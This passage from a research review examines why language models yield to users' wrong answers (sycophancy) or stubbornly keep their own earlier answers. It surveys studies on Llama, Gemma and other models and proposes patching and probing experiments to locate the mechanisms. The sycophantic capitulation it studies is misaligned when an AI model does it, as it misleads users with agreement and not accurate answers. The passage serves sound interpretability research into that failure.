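*Not One Belief* recounts that Perez and colleagues found that sycophancy increases with model size and with training on human preferences, and that Sharma and colleagues traced it partly to human judges who reward agreement. These behavioural findings do not show whether the training creates the tendency or strengthens an existing one.

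Chen and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. The earlier version has no convention for who "I" refers to, so the researchers stated the wrong answer as a plain fact. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest retrieval heads were the same in both versions. The mechanism for taking up a stated answer therefore exists before a model is trained to please users.

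Training increased the effect of the early heads. The ten strongest in the trained model had an average recovery score of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads before training. The retrieval heads scored about 0.12 both before and after training. Chen and colleagues conclude that training amplifies the components that carry an opinion and leaves answer retrieval almost unchanged.

The score measures the heads' share of the shift in the answer. A higher score means the shift has become more concentrated in those heads, but the shift itself may not have grown. Prompt format is also a confound, because only the trained model received its prompts in chat format. And because the training included more than human preferences, the comparison doesn't show which part of the training changed the heads.

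Other evidence suggests that the tendency to give way arises before preference training. The seven models that Wang and colleagues tested included Pythia and OPT, which had no training on human preferences, and every model agreed with the user's wrong answer at least 46.6% of the time. But models like Pythia and OPT know few of the answers to MMLU, so they may have repeated the user's letter only because they didn't know the answer.

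Shapira and colleagues told four models either that the user would see their answer or that only an independent grader would. If preference training had taught the models to seek approval, they should have yielded less when the user could not see the answer, but the user's false claim had a similar effect in both cases. Separate checks confirmed that the models could identify who would see the answer and act on that information. This counts against a deliberate attempt to please the user, though preference training may still have instilled a habit of yielding that persists when the user cannot see the answer. To test this, researchers would need to repeat the patching after each stage of training, with the same prompt format, and report the size of the total shift as well as each head's share of it.

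## Which internal mechanisms could produce the two tendencies, and how to test them

No published study appears to have changed anything inside a model during the two-turn advice experiment. Chen and colleagues came closest, in a test where Llama 3.1 8B answered a question and a user then objected and named another answer. They copied each attention head's output from the first round into the second.

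Their design omits much of what the advice experiment measures. The model's first answer was always visible, the objection had no stated accuracy, and the researchers did not compare the model's confidence with an ideal observer's. They kept only questions on which the model gave in to the objection, so their data contain no stubborn responses.

*Not One Belief* also connects research on confidence with research on yielding. It varies the parts of the second message separately, and links some measures of confidence to the answer the message names and others to what the message does, such as challenging or confirming. It describes the effects of messages, but a mechanistic account would still have to explain how the network produces them.

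Explanations that attribute stubbornness and over-reaction to specific parts of the network are therefore still hypotheses. Existing results rule out the simplest ones, and two experiments could test the rest.

### What the order of the prompt rules out

Gemma 3 12B's tendency to keep a visible answer disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues attributed that answer to another model. The attribution comes after the answer in the printed prompt, so the causal mask prevents it from affecting the state stored just after the answer. That state is therefore the same whether or not the model shows the bias.

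That state alone therefore cannot cause the bias. The attribution must change either what information later positions read from the earlier turn or how they process it.

This argument assumes that the text before the second message is identical in both runs. The preprint shows the changed message but not the model's turn before it, which suggests but does not confirm that the turn stayed the same. If the researchers had moved the answer into a user turn, the vectors could differ. Anyone who repeats the experiment can check this by comparing the vectors, which should match except for rounding error if the earlier text is identical.

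The argument also applies to any signal that marks text as the model's own because it is in the model's turn. That signal would also be present in both runs, so the later wording must be able to cancel it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the answer itself between turns, which changes the text before it and can change the model's state at the answer. Their effect could therefore begin earlier in the text than the effect in Gemma.

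The shown and hidden runs differ in both the letter and the wording of the second message, but the post-answer state can reflect only the letter. An experiment that copies this state between the runs must therefore use the same second message in both.

### Three explanations of stubbornness

One candidate is a stored evaluation. When the answer is visible, the network assesses it and stores the result just after the answer, as it does before a confidence rating. The model then makes its second choice using both this assessment and its knowledge of the question. In the hidden run, there is no answer to assess.

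Another candidate is an ownership marker, a signal that an answer is the model's own, which raises support for that answer whatever its quality. The third is direct attention to the earlier letter. When the model chooses again, attention heads retrieve that letter and raise its logit without using any assessment of the answer.

| Explanation | Answer shown | Answer hidden | Wrong answer inserted | Answer credited to another model |
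|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored evaluation | Rise, larger for answers the model rates highly | No rise | Little resistance to changing it | Same rise as when shown |
| Ownership marker | Rise for any answer marked as its own | No rise | Some resistance | No rise |
| Direct attention to the letter | Similar rise in log-odds for any letter | No rise | Some resistance | Same rise as when shown |
| Observed rate of changing the answer | 13.1% | 32.5% | 74.5% | 33.2%, against 31.3% when hidden |

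The inserted wrong answers do little to separate the candidates, because the task was so easy that the evidence could outweigh almost any bonus.

The last column is more informative because neither a stored evaluation nor direct attention can explain it alone. Both the evaluation and the letter are still available when the prompt credits another model. An ownership marker fits every column, but only because it specifies so little about how the extra support reaches the answer. In the remaining explanations, the attribution controls whether later positions use the earlier answer, and those positions then use either an evaluation or the letter itself.

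A model can stick to a visible choice without evaluating how good it is. In a different task, the guessing game discussed in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, the researchers randomly sampled a secret choice and put it into the conversation history. The models' later preferences followed it in about 99% of cases. No secret choice was more correct than another, so the record of the choice was enough to make the models stick to it. However, the game requires a player to stick to its choice, whereas the advice experiment invites the model to reconsider.

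### Testing where the rise in confidence comes from

The first experiment would copy the post-answer state from a run where the model sees its first answer into a run where that answer is hidden, and measure how much of the 0.21 rise in confidence this reproduces. Gemma 3 27B is the natural starting point because it is the only model in both the advice experiment and the work on post-answer states. With neutral advice, its confidence in its first answer rose by 0.144 when it saw that answer and fell by 0.079 when it did not, a gap of about 0.22. A replication would use Gemma 3 12B, the source of the 0.21 figure.

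Transplanting the post-answer state into a run where the answer letter is hidden could give a misleading null result. If that state contains only the assessment "probably right", the model has no letter to apply it to, so the transplant would do nothing even if the assessment causes the bias in ordinary runs. The experiment therefore also needs a version in which the letter stays visible and only the assessment changes.

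The choice of token position also needs care, because the answer letter ends the model's turn in the advice experiment. The next token is therefore probably an end-of-turn marker, not the line break studied in the work on verbal confidence.

1. Run the latitude questions with neutral advice, once with the first answer visible and once with a placeholder of the same token length. Use exactly the same second message in both, with no mention of whether the answer is visible. Confirm that the gap in confidence remains.
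2. Copy the vectors at the letter and at every later token in the model's turn, at every layer, from the shown run into the hidden run. This must reproduce the entire gap, because the runs do not differ anywhere else. If it does not, the code contains an error.
3. Copy only the post-answer vectors, then only the letter's vectors. Do this for all layers together and then for narrow bands, including layers 21 to 26, where Kumaran and colleagues found the strongest effects on verbal confidence.
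4. As controls, copy vectors from another question with the same letter, from another question with the opposite letter, and from a second hidden run.
5. Return to the shown run. Replace the vectors at the letter and the post-answer tokens with those from a question on which the model chose the same letter with low confidence. As a control, use a question with the same letter and similar confidence.
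6. Still in the shown run, stop all later positions from attending to the letter, and in a separate run stop them from attending to the post-answer tokens.
7. Compare two second messages that differ in one word, such as "your" against "its", and that state the same accuracy for the first answer.

The second step is useful for more than checking the code. Because of the causal mask, the second message can only get information about the visible answer from the letter and the few tokens after it. The researcher can therefore divide the whole effect among a few positions, which is rarely possible in a long prompt.

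The researcher should report the result in both probability and log-odds. If average confidence is 0.70 in the hidden run, 0.91 in the shown run and 0.80 after the transplant, the transplant has reproduced 0.10 of the 0.21 increase in probability, or 48%. In log-odds it has reproduced only 37%, because the same gain in probability requires a larger increase in log-odds as confidence approaches 1.

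If the post-answer vectors alone reproduced most of the rise, they would have to carry the answer's identity as well as any evaluation. The fourth step would show this, because a vector from an unrelated question with the opposite letter should then push the model towards that letter. A small effect would be harder to interpret, because the last answer token can carry much of the same information, as Kumaran and colleagues found for error checking. The fifth step therefore replaces both.

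| Explanation | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Stored evaluation | The rise is just as large after the low-confidence swap in step 5 as after its control |
| Direct attention to the letter | The rise survives when no later position can attend to the letter |
| Ownership marker | With accuracy matched, the rise is the same for "your" and "its" |

Blocking attention to the letter could also abolish a rise that depends on an evaluation, because later positions may need the letter to identify which option the evaluation concerns. If the rise disappears in step 6, that would therefore support direct attention only if the low-confidence swap had no effect. If both interventions reduce the rise, that would suggest that the model combines the letter with an assessment of it.

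If "your" and "its" produce different results, the researcher could test how the attribution works by recording the attention weights from later positions to the earlier answer in the run with "your", then forcing the same weights in the run with "its". If the rise returns, the attribution acts by directing attention to the answer. If it does not, information from the answer probably reaches later positions in both runs but is used differently.

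### Three explanations of the over-reaction to criticism

Opposing advice could lower too far the model's internal estimate that its first answer is correct. It could instead leave that estimate reasonable but raise the confidence the model requires to keep an answer. Or it could act late, after the network has formed a preference for its first answer, by causing other components to replace that answer with the adviser's near the output.

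The confidence levels at which Gemma 3 12B switched its answer constrain these explanations. At the switch point, the two options are equally likely after the advice, so the advice must have shifted the model's log-odds by enough to cancel their initial value. The table compares this shift with the one given by Bayes' rule, which is $\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$ for an adviser with accuracy $r$.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Initial confidence at the switch point | Shift in log-odds | Warranted shift | Excess |
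|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.77 | 1.21 | 0 | 1.21 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 2.44 | 0.41 | 2.04 |
| 70% | 0.96 | 3.18 | 0.85 | 2.33 |

A fixed penalty for being contradicted would produce the same excess in every row. A penalty of 1.21 fully explains the result for the 50% adviser but leaves about 0.8 and 1.1 unexplained for the other two. A single raised threshold doesn't fit either. If Gemma updated its estimate perfectly and only the threshold were wrong, the threshold for keeping its answer would have to be 0.77 against the first adviser, 0.88 against the second and 0.91 against the third. It would rise with the adviser's accuracy, even though the estimate already takes that accuracy into account.

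This pattern is consistent with a general push away from the first answer plus too much weight on the stated accuracy. However, the calculation uses three points from one model, with the first answer hidden, and calibration errors affect it most at confidences as high as 0.96. The sharp switch points are also evidence against a late override that ignores confidence, because such an override would replace confident answers as often as uncertain ones.

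When a model keeps its answer despite a suggestion, it can be hard to tell whether it has a high threshold for revising or gives the suggestion little credibility. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) treats confidence in the current answer and the credibility of new evidence as separate quantities, and uses them to describe three small models. SmolLM3-3B behaved as if every suggestion were fully credible. GPT-4o-mini behaved as if its threshold for revising were high, even when the suggestion was correct. Qwen3-4B was more selective. But GPT-4o-mini would behave the same way if it had an ordinary threshold and gave suggestions little credibility.

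Models may change their answers because a message names an alternative, rather than because it contradicts them. In *Not One Belief*, naming the correct answer led models to fix many of their errors, whether or not the message also said "you are wrong". Asking again or agreeing with the model fixed almost none. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 8B copied the named answer word for word in 70% to 91% of these corrections. Part of Gemma's over-reaction could therefore be a tendency to adopt any answer named in a message. A message that mentions the other option without recommending it would test this.

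Confidence ratings given after a model changes its answer are weak evidence about a late override. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) challenged vision-language models, which process images as well as text, and asked how confident they were in their first and second answers. Average confidence never moved by more than 0.079, however many answers changed. GPT-5.6 Luna's confidence rose by 0.033 under a challenge that produced an adjusted capitulation rate of 61.3 points.

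If those models' internal estimates of the new answers had stayed low, and their ratings reflected those estimates, their confidence should have fallen. It stayed stable, which suggests that the estimates changed rather than being overridden at a late stage. However, if ratings depend mainly on which answer the model has committed to, as Kumaran found, a model could produce a high confidence rating for any answer it has just given.

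### Following an estimate through opposing advice

The second experiment would track the internal evaluation and the final output before and after the advice. The original post-answer state provides only the earlier evaluation, because the causal mask prevents the advice from changing it. Any re-evaluation must appear at a later position, which the experiment can provide by repeating the first answer after the advice.

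1. Run Gemma 3 27B with its first answer visible and with neutral, supporting or opposing advice, at stated accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70%.
2. After the advice, add the same short sentence in every run, restating the first answer and ending with a line break.
3. Train a probe at this new line break, on separate questions without an adviser, to estimate the probability that the restated answer is correct. Adjust its outputs so that they match actual accuracy.
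4. Test the probe on runs in which the message gives the city's true latitude instead of advice. The estimate should rise for correct answers and fall sharply for wrong ones. If it does not, the probe cannot measure a change of estimate.
5. Continue each run in two ways from the same line break. One continuation asks for a final answer, and the other asks for the probability that the restated answer is correct.
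6. In the first continuation, use a probe at every layer of the final position to follow which option leads.
7. Copy the vector at the new line break from the neutral run into the opposing run, and record both the answer and the rating. Then copy the outputs of individual heads and MLPs at the final position.

Suppose the model starts with a confidence of 0.80 and an adviser who is right 60% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to 0.73, so it should keep its answer. The shift of 2.44 in the table above would instead lower it to 0.26. All three explanations can account for that output, but they differ on the steps inside the model that lead to it.

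| Explanation | Estimate after the advice | Leading option at the final position | After restoring the neutral evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed estimate | About 0.26 | The adviser's, once the model forms a preference | First answer returns |
| Changed threshold | About 0.73 | The adviser's, once the model forms a preference | Little change |
| Late override | About 0.73 | The first answer, then the adviser's | Little change |

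The changed-estimate explanation would fail if the probe's estimate stayed near the ideal observer's but the model still switched answers. The changed-threshold explanation would fail if the model abandoned only answers whose estimates had fallen below 0.5, because an ordinary threshold would explain that. The late-override explanation would fail if, in runs where the model gave up its first answer, that answer did not lead at any layer. Chen and colleagues found that user opinions arrive early in Llama, which already counts against a late override in that model.

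The sixth step uses probes because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the logit lens detects only information that is already in a form the output matrix can decode. A preference for the first answer could exist in another form, and the lens would not detect it.

Measures of sensitivity and criterion cannot replace the probe because they cannot distinguish a uniform drop in the estimate from a higher threshold for keeping an answer. Each question receives opposing advice whether or not the first answer is correct, so either change would make the model abandon more correct answers and more wrong ones. The rating in the fifth step provides a partial check, since a change in the threshold alone should leave the rating near 0.73.

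The main risk is that the probe learns the model's readiness to commit instead of its estimate of correctness. Training the probe on correctness reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the two are usually correlated. To test for this, the researcher could offer the model a large reward, before it restates its answer, for keeping its first answer if that answer is right. The offer should change the model's readiness to commit but not its estimate, so if the probe's output changed, the probe would be measuring readiness to commit.

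### Whether each tendency has a single mechanism

In either experiment, each intervention might account for only part of the effect, and an average over all questions would not show why. If copying the letter reproduces half of the rise in confidence on average, it may reproduce half on every question, or all of it on some questions and none on others. Only the second pattern would suggest that the model uses different mechanisms for different questions. The researcher would therefore have to report results for each question and check that the same questions fall into the same group when the prompts are reworded.

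If the letter and the post-answer state each reproduce 80% of the rise on the same question, they are probably redundant routes for the same information, and removing either one will have little effect. Interventions should affect separate mechanisms differently. For example, one intervention might remove the bias on latitude questions but not on maths problems, while another does the reverse.

Some of this evidence already exists for yielding. Chen and colleagues linked certain heads in Llama to bare doubt. Restoring some of these heads to their first-round outputs moved Llama towards its correct answer after bare doubt, but away from it after the user named an alternative. Llama is therefore unlikely to use a single mechanism for every kind of criticism, though it might still use only one for advice that always names an option.

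Some changes of answer that look like yielding also happen without criticism. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), which studies debates between models, counts a change as strict conformity only if the model kept its answer when it reflected alone but adopted another model's answer after seeing that model's position without its reasoning. There were 960 such cases and 1,923 cases of reconsideration. Initial confidence differed little, averaging 96.7 for strict conformity, 96.4 for reconsideration and 97.4 for answers that stayed the same. A model may change its answer just because someone asks again, so both proposed experiments need their neutral runs.

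One mechanism might instead produce both tendencies. A model might give too much weight to any answer stated in the prompt, if it treats the source as relevant. It would then over-react to advice when its own answer is hidden, because only the adviser's answer gets the extra weight. Showing the model its own answer would give that answer extra weight too, making the model seem stubborn. The results with another model's answer fit this account only if Gemma ignored that answer because the source's accuracy was unknown.

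The opinion heads in Llama 3.1 8B could be used to test whether the two tendencies share a mechanism. These heads scored low on standard measures of copying repeated text, so they seem to carry which answer someone has put forward, not just a word to repeat. A researcher would first have to show that this model keeps its earlier answer more often when that answer is visible. The researcher would then take runs with neutral advice and the answer visible, and replace the opinion heads' outputs with those from runs where the answer was hidden. If the extra confidence disappeared, the heads that carry a user's opinion would also carry the model's own earlier answer. If it remained, and the same heads still controlled the response to opposing advice, the two tendencies would have at least partly separate mechanisms.
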